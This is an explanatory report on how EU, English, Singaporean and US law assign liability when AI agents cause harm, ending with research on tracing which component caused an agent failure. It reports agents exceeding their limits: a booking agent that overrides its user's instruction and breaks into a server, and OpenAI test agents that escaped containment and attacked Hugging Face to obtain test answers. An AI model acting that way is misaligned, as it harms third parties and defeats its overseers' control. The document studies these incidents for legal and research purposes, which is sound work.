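The model developer has duties even if the agent does nothing dangerous. Article 53 requires the developer to document the model for regulators and to inform companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limits. EU-OSHA (2024) lists the two annexes that set out what these documents must contain. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act regards as posing systemic risk, must also test them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

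For the other companies, most duties depend on whether the system is "high-risk". As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of such a product, or if its intended use falls within one of eight areas such as education or justice. Most agents are AI systems under the Act, but many are not high-risk, and Alice's booking agent almost certainly isn't. If it isn't, Y's main duty is to ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, and both Y and D must help their staff understand the technology.

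The list is much longer for an agent that sorts job applications, because recruitment is one of the eight areas. Y must manage risks throughout the system's life, check its training data, document the design, enable automatic logging and make it possible for people to oversee the system. D must follow Y's instructions for use, appoint competent people to supervise the agent, monitor how it works and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. D must also tell its workers before using such a system on them.

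Tool providers have no comparable role. Instead, Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the system's provider needs to comply. Free and open-source tools are exempt if they are publicly available, but open-source general-purpose models are not.

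In the earlier example of 14 companies, Y would need at most 12 such agreements, one with each company except D and itself, instead of arrangements between all 91 pairs. But Y cannot make an agreement with the supplier of a tool it doesn't know about. An orchestrator that wants to sell a high-risk agent will therefore probably have to restrict the agent to exempt tools and an approved list of others.

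*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. It also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 25, until 2 December 2027 for the eight areas of use and until 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product safety laws. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. The duties of model developers have applied since 2 August 2025. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the transparency duties in Article 50 were not postponed in the same way and have applied since 2 August 2026.

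### When a deployer becomes a provider

A company's actions can change its role. Under Article 25(1), a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or makes another system high-risk by changing its intended purpose.

Suppose D bought Y's agent for booking travel and now uses it to reject job applicants. D has changed the agent's intended purpose, so D takes on all the provider's duties for this use. Y is no longer the provider of that system, but Article 25(2), as amended in 2026, requires Y to help D by supplying technical documentation, describing known limitations and failures, and allowing access for testing.

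Y can easily avoid this duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its agent into a high-risk system. Many orchestrators will presumably include this restriction in their terms. D would then have to document and test an agent whose inner workings it cannot see. This resembles Bobek's complaint that page owners had duties but no power, though D can avoid the problem by not using the agent for recruitment.

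General-purpose agents make it harder to tell when this happens. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, but an agent sold to "help with office work" could both book trains and compare applicants. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

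### Does the Act fit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on three assumptions that agents weaken: that a system's boundaries are clear when it goes into use, that its risks then remain fairly stable, and that the people responsible have clearly separate roles. An agent that picks up new tools and adapts its plans during a task fits none of them well.

In an Anthropic experiment, the company's model Claude ran an office vending machine. In a later version at the *Wall Street Journal*, the agent lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A European shop owner with a similar agent would get little from either the AI law or the product liability law. The agent would probably not be high-risk under the AI law, and the owner's loss would be purely financial, which the product liability law does not cover.

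An agent's behaviour can also shift as its interactions accumulate. Reed and colleagues call this "runtime behavioural drift", a term they take from *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini and colleagues, 2026). Under the AI Act, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in its initial assessment and it affects compliance or the intended purpose. Drift could meet that definition even though nobody decided to modify anything. It would then be unclear whether the agent needs a new assessment, and whether D becomes the provider because the drift happened while D was using it.

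In the Act's favour, its definition of an AI system expressly includes systems that act autonomously and adapt after release, and providers must consider foreseeable misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. Jenkins and colleagues are also more moderate than Gardhouse and colleagues. They accept that duties attached to roles do not match an agent's whole workflow, but they think the task is to make existing duties work across the supply chain rather than create accountability from nothing. The 12 written agreements could partly achieve this for high-risk agents.

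For ordinary agents, the main problem seems to be that few duties apply, more than that the roles are poorly defined. Even with better definitions of provider and deployer, Y would not have had to build an approval check into Alice's agent. The 2026 amendments did little to change this. Their new annex mentions agentic AI only as a category of technology for which testing bodies can seek official recognition.

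Supervision is also divided. The Commission supervises general-purpose models and, with some exceptions, systems that the model provider's own corporate group builds on them. If Y builds its agent on another company's model, a national authority normally supervises Y. Two regulators may therefore examine Y's agent after an incident, whereas an agent built entirely by one company would usually have only one regulator.

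### The directive that was withdrawn

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a third law for cases like Z's, the AI Liability Directive. It would have covered fault-based claims for any damage that national law compensates, including companies' financial losses. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The proposal would not have made any company strictly liable. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, even before the victim had sued, and presume a breach of duty if a defendant refused. It would also have let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output if the victim established the fault, showed that it had probably influenced the output, and proved that the output had caused the damage.

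Z could not have used the disclosure rule, because Alice's agent is not high-risk. The causal presumption would have applied to her agent only if the court considered proof excessively difficult. If it did, and Z showed that Y carelessly omitted an approval check, Z might not have had to prove that the omission led the agent to break in. Without the directive, Z depends on each country's ordinary rules of evidence. The withdrawal therefore matters more to businesses than to consumers, who have similar presumptions under the Product Liability Directive for damage it covers.

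### Roles or influence

A company's position can differ sharply between the two laws and the GDPR, as this table shows for the employer variant.

| Company | GDPR, for the exposed files | Product Liability Directive, for Ben's videos | AI Act, for the booking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Usually a processor during the task; may have to prove it was not responsible | Liable if the model is defective | Must document the model and inform Y |
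| Tool provider | Processor or no role | Liable if the tool is defective | No specific duties |
| Orchestrator (Y) | Liable if the agent exceeded D's instructions | Liable for the agent as a whole | Must tell people they are dealing with AI |
| Deployer (D) | Probably a controller | Not liable as a mere customer | Few duties |

Liability under the Product Liability Directive depends first on who made the product, and duties under the AI Act depend first on who put the system on the market or used it, whereas joint controllership depends on actual influence. Y can therefore learn most of its duties under these two laws before launching its agent, and Ben knows whom to sue without first finding out who decided what.

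Fixed roles can also leave out the company with the most practical influence. D chose which files the agent could open and whether anyone had to approve its actions, yet it owes Ben nothing under the directive. Those choices matter under the GDPR, so it is more likely to reach D. It is also more likely to reach companies that neither made nor sold anything, such as IAB Europe, which only wrote rules for others.

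What a company actually did also matters under the directive and the AI Act, but only at particular points. Under the directive, it matters whether a manufacturer authorised a component, and under the AI Act, a deployer becomes a provider if it changes what the agent is for. Under joint controllership, by contrast, the analysis of every operation starts with a company's influence.

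## How do negligence law and the courts treat the suppliers and users of AI?

Z cannot recover its lost business under the GDPR, the Product Liability Directive or the AI Act. It would probably sue for negligence, the part of private law that makes people and companies pay for harm they cause through carelessness. Negligence law has no fixed roles such as manufacturer or controller. A court compares what each defendant did with what a reasonable person in the same position would have done.

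Courts have decided few such cases about AI, so much of the analysis comes from lawyers working through examples. In Singapore, IMDA's working group applied the law to Alice's case step by step. In Britain, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a government-backed group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a draft statement in January 2026 and the final text in July. Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote the statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. It does not bind the courts, but Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that they have often cited the UKJT's earlier statements on digital assets.

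### Did anyone owe Z a duty?

Z has to prove four things against each company it sues:

- Duty: the company had to take care not to harm someone in Z's position.
- Breach: it took less care than a reasonable company would have.
- Causation: this failure caused Z's loss.
- Remoteness: a reasonable company could have foreseen that kind of loss.

In Singapore, a duty of care depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, how close the parties' relationship was, and whether policy reasons weigh against a duty. The working group agreed that all the suppliers could foresee that carelessness might damage Z. Closeness was harder to establish, because Y had no dealings with Z, and if Y owes Z a duty simply because Z has servers on the internet, it owes one to the whole world. Some members replied that a company with more control over where and how an agent works should have the possible victims in mind.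 Z also has a better argument than most strangers, because Y sells an agent that opens users' stored documents, so Y can expect the agent to use services like Z's.

English courts seldom award damages in negligence for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant. Singapore's courts apply the same test to every kind of loss. Z's claim for lost business might therefore fail in England even if it succeeded in Singapore.

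The UKJT pays more attention to how general a product is. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UKJT thinks the developer of a narrow tool, such as software that helps radiologists read scans, may owe patients a duty, but only if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to spot. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses that it could not foresee or that others had not tested enough.

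Alice's model developer can argue in its defence that it did not know about her class. But it trained the model to control a browser, so it can hardly call the use of a browser on other companies' websites unforeseeable.

The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complains in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that powerful developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. Those organisations are often less powerful and not in the best position to identify risks. The committee wants responsibility to lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. This does not contradict the UKJT, which was describing existing law rather than proposing reforms. If the UKJT is right about the law, the committee has more reason to want it changed.

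The UKJT also thinks that an application developer may be more likely to owe a duty if it has issued updates to deal with risks. This could discourage Y from repairing its agent. A&O Shearman expects the pressure to make repairs to be stronger, because leaving a known fault alone makes both an accident and a finding of carelessness more likely.

### What would reasonable care have required?

The Singapore group first considered what each party controlled, then what it could reasonably have done with that control. The table below summarises the result and gives each party's likely defence in the last column. The original case has no deployer, so the row for the employer, D, draws on the general list of actors in the annex to IMDA's paper.

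| Party | What it controls | What care might have required | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests, built-in limits | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts; disclose how reliably it asks for confirmation | It did not know how Y would use the model |
| Browser tool provider | The tool's code, access to it, limits on its use | Perhaps block websites known to be harmful | The tool carried out every command correctly |
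| Orchestrator (Y) | Standing instructions, choice of tools, approval features | Test whether the agent obeys users and avoids illegal acts; add safeguards if it does not; disclose remaining risks | It warned users about unexpected actions |
| Deployer (D) | Which data the agent may reach, approval rules, permitted uses | Restrict access; test and monitor the agent from time to time | It bought a standard product |
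| User (Alice) | Her instructions, and watching or approving what the agent does | What a "reasonable non-technical user" would do | She told the agent to ask her first |
| Cloud provider (Z) | Its own security, but not the agent | Industry-standard protection, perhaps also measures to keep agents out | It had that protection |

Members disagreed about how much to expect from the model developer. Some would limit its task to general risks, such as invented facts or leaks of data, because nobody can test a model for every use. Others thought the developer should do more, because it has the most control over how the model behaves. Members were also unsure how much care to expect from Alice, because there is little point in having an agent if a careful user must watch it all the time, particularly for a booking at midnight.

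Warnings did not settle the matter either. Warning users about a danger can be part of taking care, but a general-purpose agent can fail in so many ways that Y could say little more than that the agent may act unpredictably. Some members feared that every supplier would issue such a warning and leave all the risk with the user. A warning to Alice also does not protect Z, which never saw it.

If all the parties took reasonable care, as the group thought possible, Z would recover nothing in negligence. But a court would first look closely at Y's approval check. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that courts weigh the burden of an available precaution against the seriousness of the harm. If other orchestrators already made their software wait for a person's approval before an agent could go beyond ordinary browsing, Y would struggle to explain why it relied on the model to ask for it. Y's best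 answer is that a break-in may consist of many commands that look harmless one at a time, and a filter that blocked them all would also block the bookings.

A victim's own carelessness reduces the damages. The UKJT, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, gives the examples of a user who ignores a system's warnings or fails to step in when errors first appear. Likewise, if a victim like Z had used outdated security and a court found it 20 per cent to blame for a $100,000 loss, it would receive $80,000.

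### Could anyone have foreseen a break-in?

The law normally requires a defendant to have foreseen only the kind of harm, not the way it came about. Harm may therefore be foreseeable even when the event that caused it seems freakish, such as an AI personal assistant hacking a server to book a class. IMDA gives the example of a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company may never have imagined theft, but it could foresee that the agent might cause financial loss through bad trades, and that may be enough.

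The line between the kind of harm and the manner in which it happens is not always clear. Y has a better argument if the harm is described as "damage to a stranger's computer system" than if it is described as "financial loss", which almost any agent that handles money could foreseeably cause. The UKJT's wording may help defendants a little. The UKJT considers a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless "acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Y could argue that a break-in is a different kind of act from a mistaken booking. The UKJT also wrote "developer and/or deployer", which leaves open which of them should pay.

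Members of the Singapore group suggested another way around the problem, which is to treat unpredictable behavior as foreseeable because everybody knows that agents act unpredictably. *Law at the Speed of AI* takes the same view. Taken literally, this would make every kind of harm foreseeable, and the foreseeability requirement would no longer limit liability. The Singapore paper acknowledges that foreseeability remains a problem unless one can name a defined type of harm.

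Courts judge whether a harm was foreseeable by what a reasonable company could have known at the time the defendant failed to take care. Recent incidents have made break-ins by AI agents easier to foresee. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that a man in Australia asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. An orchestrator that launched an agent in 2024 could plausibly say that it had not expected a break-in, but it would find that very difficult to say if it launched the same agent today.

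### Causation, and acts that nobody answers for

The usual test of causation is whether the loss would have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. Several companies can meet this test at once. If either better training or an approval check in Y's software would alone have prevented the break-in, the model developer and Y both caused it. Alice is in a better position because the model's written reasoning mentioned her instruction and then set it aside, which suggests that more careful wording would have made no difference.

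The test fails when several careless acts together cause a loss but no single one was necessary for it. Suppose three companies' agents flood Z's servers with requests, and any two companies' agents would have been enough to bring the servers down. Each company can truthfully say that Z would have suffered the same loss without its agents. In such cases, English law has a principle called material contribution, which treats causation as proved if a company's carelessness contributed materially to the damage. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the UKJT added this principle to its final text and saw "no reason in principle" why it should not apply to AI. Courts have so far used it mainly in industrial disease and medical negligence cases.

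Z might prefer not to have to look for carelessness. If a human assistant had broken into Z's servers while doing her job, Z could perhaps have sued her employer under vicarious liability, which makes employers pay for certain wrongs of their staff even when the employers took care. This does not work for an AI agent because, as Mishcon de Reya explains, one party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and software is not a legal person. D would be vicariously liable if Alice had used the agent carelessly, but she seems to have been more careful than most users. An employer that replaces an assistant with an agent may therefore reduce its liability to strangers, even if the agent is more likely to harm them.

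Duties that a party cannot delegate are an exception. *New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the UKJT's example of a hospital trust that buys a faulty diagnostic tool. The trust must compensate the injured patient and cannot blame the developer, though it can then seek a contribution from the developer. Such duties are rare. They protect people in the defendant's care, such as patients, pupils and prisoners, so they would not help Z.

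The Singapore group also considered the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 English case in which water from a burst reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The reservoir's owner had to pay even though he had not been careless. Some members thought an agent that escapes its instructions is rather like the water, while others hesitated to call agents dangerous things. The comparison seems weak for a booking assistant, since courts have limited the rule to unusual and hazardous uses of land.

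So Z may be left with its loss, for example because nobody was careless or because Z cannot prove who was. The Law Gazette reports that the UKJT statement warns of possible "liability gaps" where autonomous systems make it hard to prove causation. The UKJT remains confident that judges can extend existing law case by case. According to A&O Shearman, however, it accepts that this may be difficult for highly autonomous agents unless the law develops.

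### The American rule for component suppliers

American courts have long dealt with products assembled from several companies' parts. Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the case law, makes the supplier of a component liable for harm to people or property in two situations:

1. The component was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
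2. The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the design of the product, the integration made the product defective, and this defect caused the harm.

A company that sells sound brake pads to a car maker is therefore not liable if the car maker fits them to a vehicle that is too heavy for them, but it may be liable if its engineers helped design the braking system. The rule spares suppliers from investigating every product that might contain their parts, since the assembler usually knows more about the finished product.

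Under this rule, the developer of the model in Alice's agent is liable if the model was defective because it overrode her instruction. If the model was sound and only its combination with Y's software was unsafe, the developer's liability depends on how closely it worked with Y. A developer that sells the same access to every customer hardly participates in Y's design, but one whose staff helped Y set permissions and test the agent probably does. As with the UKJT's remark about updates, a supplier may be less likely to be liable if it doesn't help, even though its help might have made the agent less dangerous.

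Z would gain little from the rule, since American product liability law generally does not cover purely financial losses. The rule would be more useful to someone like Ben, whose family videos the agent deleted, if the court treats stored data as property and software as a product.

*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, develops principles for AI from this body of law. It proposes that courts consider the companies' relative expertise, the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient, the setting in which the system operates, whether a supplier should have foreseen the particular use, and how far each company took part in the outcome. These factors are sensible, but in Alice's case they point to different parties. The model developer has the most expertise, Y could probably have added an approval check most cheaply, and in the employer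 variant D knew most about the setting. A court would still have to decide which factor matters most.

Srinivasan, in a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, makes a more basic objection. The component rule assumes that somebody chose the parts in advance, but an agent may choose other companies' agents and tools during a task. It is then unclear whether the orchestrator counts as the assembler of parts it never selected. The objection is good for the PDF converter that Alice's agent found on the web. It does not apply to the model and the browser, which Y selected before it sold the agent, so the rule works for them much as it does for brakes.

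### What courts have decided so far

The decisions so far concern different technologies and areas of law, and several of them settle only whether a claim may continue.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal gave a final judgment on a much simpler automated system than an AI agent. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and failed to update some security credentials, which cut its software off from market prices. A customer's trading program then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing that the customer must have known they were a mistake. A majority of the court disagreed. For a program that follows fixed rules, the majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing it, and this programmer had not known of any mistake. The dissenting judge would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought of the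 trades. IMDA doubts that the majority's test suits AI agents, because they may make choices that no programmer considered.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction after travelling, which contradicted another page of the airline's website. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A small claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees.

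That decision ended the claim, but it doesn't bind other courts. It also doesn't show how to divide responsibility, because Moffatt sued only the airline and nobody considered the chatbot's supplier. The UKJT thinks an English court would probably reach the same result, attributing a chatbot's statements to the business that presents it as speaking with that business's authority, and not to the model's developer.

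In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued a supplier of recruitment software, but not the employers that used it. Derek Mobley had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected for all of them. He alleged discrimination on grounds including race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. The employers had allegedly handed Workday part of their traditional task of choosing and rejecting applicants. In May 2025, the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

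If the theory succeeds, an orchestrator whose product makes decisions for its customers could share their duties under discrimination law. The theory would not directly help Z, because Z's claim does not arise from a duty that D delegated to Y.

The component rule came up in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. She sued the company behind the app, its founders and Google. She alleged that the founders had begun developing the underlying model while they worked at Google, and that Google had taken a substantial part in integrating its technology into the app. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims, including the claim against Google as a component manufacturer. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design.

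At that stage, the judge had to assume Garcia's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google had supplied a defective component or participated in the app's design. The ruling shows that an American court may apply the component rule to an AI model, but not how much participation is enough to make a supplier liable.

Public authorities have also begun to sue. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's unfair trade practices law, asking the court to end what the complaint calls a public nuisance. The case concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users, so it deals more with conversation than with actions taken by an AI agent.

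### California against OpenAI

*People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* is closer to Alice's case because it concerns agents that broke into someone else's computers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed it in a San Francisco court on 16 November 2026 against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarises the main allegation, that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face in July over roughly two and a half days. They had escaped from a test environment that should have kept them off the internet. Hugging Face found that the agents had been trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test and had reached five customer datasets.

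In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, with their usual safeguards removed, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company also points to stronger safeguards and to the technical reports it has published since the attack.

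Bonta's case relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights a community shares. It is not a negligence claim, although the arguments about foreseeability and care resemble one. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return improperly obtained money, give up any profits from the alleged violations and pay up to $2,500 for each violation. None of this would directly compensate Hugging Face for its losses.

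The case is also unlikely to show how responsibility should be divided between suppliers, because OpenAI was the model developer, orchestrator and deployer. It had trained the models, built the test environment and put the agents to work. A judgment could still influence cases with several companies if it established what careful testing of an agent requires.

| Case | Type of system | Defendant | Result so far |
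|---|---|---|---|
| *Quoine v B2C2* | Trading program with fixed rules | Exchange operator | Final judgment in 2020: the trades were binding |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Chatbot | Business using it | Final small claims decision in 2024: the airline paid |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Recruitment software | Software supplier | Early rulings in 2024 and 2025 let claims continue |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Chatbot | App company, its founders and Google | Early ruling in 2025, then a settlement in 2026 |
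| Florida's suit | Chatbot | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Filed in June 2026 |
| California's suit | AI agents | Two OpenAI entities | Filed in November 2026 |

### "The AI did it"

California has barred the kind of argument that Air Canada tried. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers every company that contributed to the agent in Alice's case, and probably Alice too.

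Under the statute, Y could not argue that it isn't responsible because the agent decided to break in. Defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was more at fault. Y could therefore say that it had tested the agent properly, that no reasonable company would have expected a break-in, or that the model developer was mainly to blame. The statute doesn't create strict liability, so Z would still lose if everyone had taken reasonable care.

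Srinivasan argues that AB 316 was written with a single AI system in mind and does not specify which company is barred from blaming the AI when three companies' agents interact. The wording seems to answer this, since it applies to any defendant that developed, modified or used the AI alleged to have caused the harm. Her criticism is stronger on how the loss is divided, because the companies can still blame each other and AB 316 has no rule for dividing it. She suggests that legislators could make the companies jointly and severally liable, divide the loss by fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise.

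### Lawsuits instead of rules

How well American courts handle such cases matters more because the federal government wants to rely on them. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on the White House's position. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm.

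There is a reasonable case for relying on the courts, because they can examine a failure that has already happened, while regulators would have to predict how agents will fail. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that negligence law can push companies to improve their testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior of Drexel University added that courts don't always need to look inside an AI system to find fault. If a driverless car runs a red light, for example, the circumstances may be enough.

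But the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only if it might lose. Calo also thinks that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence while the industry is still working out what precautions are reasonable. The main federal law against hacking is of limited use because it requires intent, which is hard to prove when nobody told the agent to do what it did. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns in Stanciuc's article that existing law might leave nobody liable when an agent does something a person could be prosecuted for.

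Weil warned of the result that the Singapore group thought possible for Alice. Bessent's principle would avoid that result only if creators were liable without proof of carelessness, which is mostly not the case under existing law. It is also unclear whether "creators" means the model developer, the orchestrator or both.

Members of Congress have proposed two changes to the law. Under a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, developers would be liable if they had not reasonably restricted their models' ability to hack. Z would still have to show that the restrictions were inadequate, but would no longer have to argue that a model developer owes a duty to a stranger. A draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, so Z could recover even if nobody was at fault. Both proposals focus on developers, whereas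 under the UKJT's reading of English law, a stranger would more often have a claim against the companies that build applications on the models or deploy them.

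## Can anyone show which component caused the harm?

Even under strict liability, Z would have to prove what caused its loss. If several companies are liable, they need similar evidence to divide the cost among themselves.

An investigator has to find out where the agent went wrong, which component produced that step, and whether a different component would have prevented the harm. In Alice's case, the step might be the first command aimed at breaking into Z's server. The model proposed it, Y's software let it through, and the browser carried it out. It is harder to establish whether a better model or an approval check would have stopped the break-in, because that requires a comparison with a run that never happened.

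### Who has the records?

The orchestrator usually has the fullest record, since every message between the model and the tools passes through its software.

| Record | What it can show | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions, stored memory and the text sent to the model | What information the model received | Orchestrator; also the model developer if it hosts the model and keeps the text |
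| Model version and settings | Exactly which model produced a reply | Model developer, and perhaps the orchestrator |
| The model's replies and written reasoning | Which steps it proposed | Orchestrator and model developer |
| Tool calls and their results | What the agent actually did | Orchestrator and tool provider |
| Permissions and approvals | Who gave the agent access | Deployer and orchestrator |
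| Server logs | What reached the victim's systems | Victim |

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the missing records matter. The researchers collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had experts mark the responsible component and step in each. An AI investigator with access to the full records identified the right component in 66 per cent of cases and the right step in 30 per cent. When the researchers hid the inputs and the system's configuration, the figures fell to 54 and 17 per cent. Z would have even less information, because it has only its own server logs.

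Z could ask a court to order disclosure, but that takes time and money, and the companies may object that the records contain trade secrets. IMDA calls this an "acute practical evidential problem" and accepts that in many situations nobody will be able to establish the full facts.

### Why a rerun may not repeat the event

An engineer can often reproduce a failure in ordinary software by running the program again. But an agent may behave differently the second time, even with the same instructions, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. Outsiders can't always control the amount of randomness. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, had to use two of their four models at default settings because the models' interfaces didn't allow others.

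The agent itself may also have changed since the incident. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could edit their own memory files and operating instructions, which the software fed to the model at every turn. They also installed a new version of the agent software during their two-week study. An investigator who arrived a week after an incident would have needed copies of the old files and software.

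An agent's behavior also depends on outside conditions. Alice's agent broke in while Z's service was down for maintenance. If someone repeated her request the next day, the agent would open the document without breaking in.

Suppose investigators nevertheless recreate that midnight exactly and run the agent 100 times. It breaks in on eight of those runs. With a newer model it breaks in twice, and with an approval check in Y's software it never does. These invented results would be good evidence that the check would have prevented the harm, and fair evidence that the newer model would have. A court would still have two components to consider, because changing either one could have prevented the harm.

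In practice, reruns have helped only a little. Chen and colleagues let their AI investigator restart a failed run from the step it suspected and test the effect of changing something. This raised its accuracy in identifying the step from 30 to 33 per cent, and in identifying the component by less than one percentage point.

### How well can researchers trace a failure?

Research on automatic tracing began with Zhang, Yin and colleagues' *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). They collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents with different roles worked together to answer difficult questions. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total finding the responsible agent and step in each log, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of the cases. When language models were given the logs, they identified the correct agent in 53.5 per cent of cases at best and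 the correct step in 14.2 per cent. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

Results have improved considerably since then. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) describes a method that starts from the final result and works backwards through the points where one agent handed work to another. It gives a language model the linked steps in detail and only an outline of the rest. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the method identified the right agent in 69.6 per cent of the same 184 failures and the right step in 46.2 per cent. The model was given the correct answer to each original question, which makes the task easier.

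Bakish and colleagues used a method that didn't rely on the correct answers. One AI agent turned each log into a diagram of how earlier work influenced later work, and another followed the links backwards, checking them against the log. This method found the right step in 55.2 per cent of cases on teams put together by an algorithm, but in only 29.3 per cent on a system designed by people. The human-designed system's logs were about six times as long on average, which probably explains part of the difference.

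The original error is hard to find when an agent has worked for hours. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failed runs in which that error typically came 48 steps before the end. At best, Luo and colleagues identified the exact step in 23.6 per cent of these runs. Accepting any answer within five steps of the error raises the figure only to 36 per cent.

Methods for finding the decisive error can score much higher when researchers plant the error themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes how a large collection of such failures, Who&When Pro, was built. Its creators took successful runs, inserted a controlled error into each, and kept only those that then failed, so the cause of each failure is known. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a small program to rank the steps of a run by how likely each was to be the decisive error. It found 90.9 per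 cent of the planted errors but only 27.1 per cent of the natural errors in the collection by Chen and colleagues. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the program had far fewer natural failures to learn from and their logs were longer. The lower figure is still more relevant to a court, which deals with natural failures.

| Study | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 184 natural | 53.5% | 14.2% |
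| Luo and colleagues | The same 184, with correct answers supplied | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | 125 of these, from automatically assembled teams | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | The other 58, from a hand-built system | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Luo and colleagues | 1,140 long runs | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| Duan and colleagues | 218 natural | Not reported | 27.1% |

A method can be good at naming the agent responsible for a failure but poor at naming the step. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) improved a small model together with the software around it. On the failures collected by Chen and colleagues, their system named the right agent in 70.8 per cent of cases but the right step in only 28.9 per cent. A differently trained version of the same model named the right step more often, in 38.4 per cent of cases, but the right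 agent less often, in 47 per cent.

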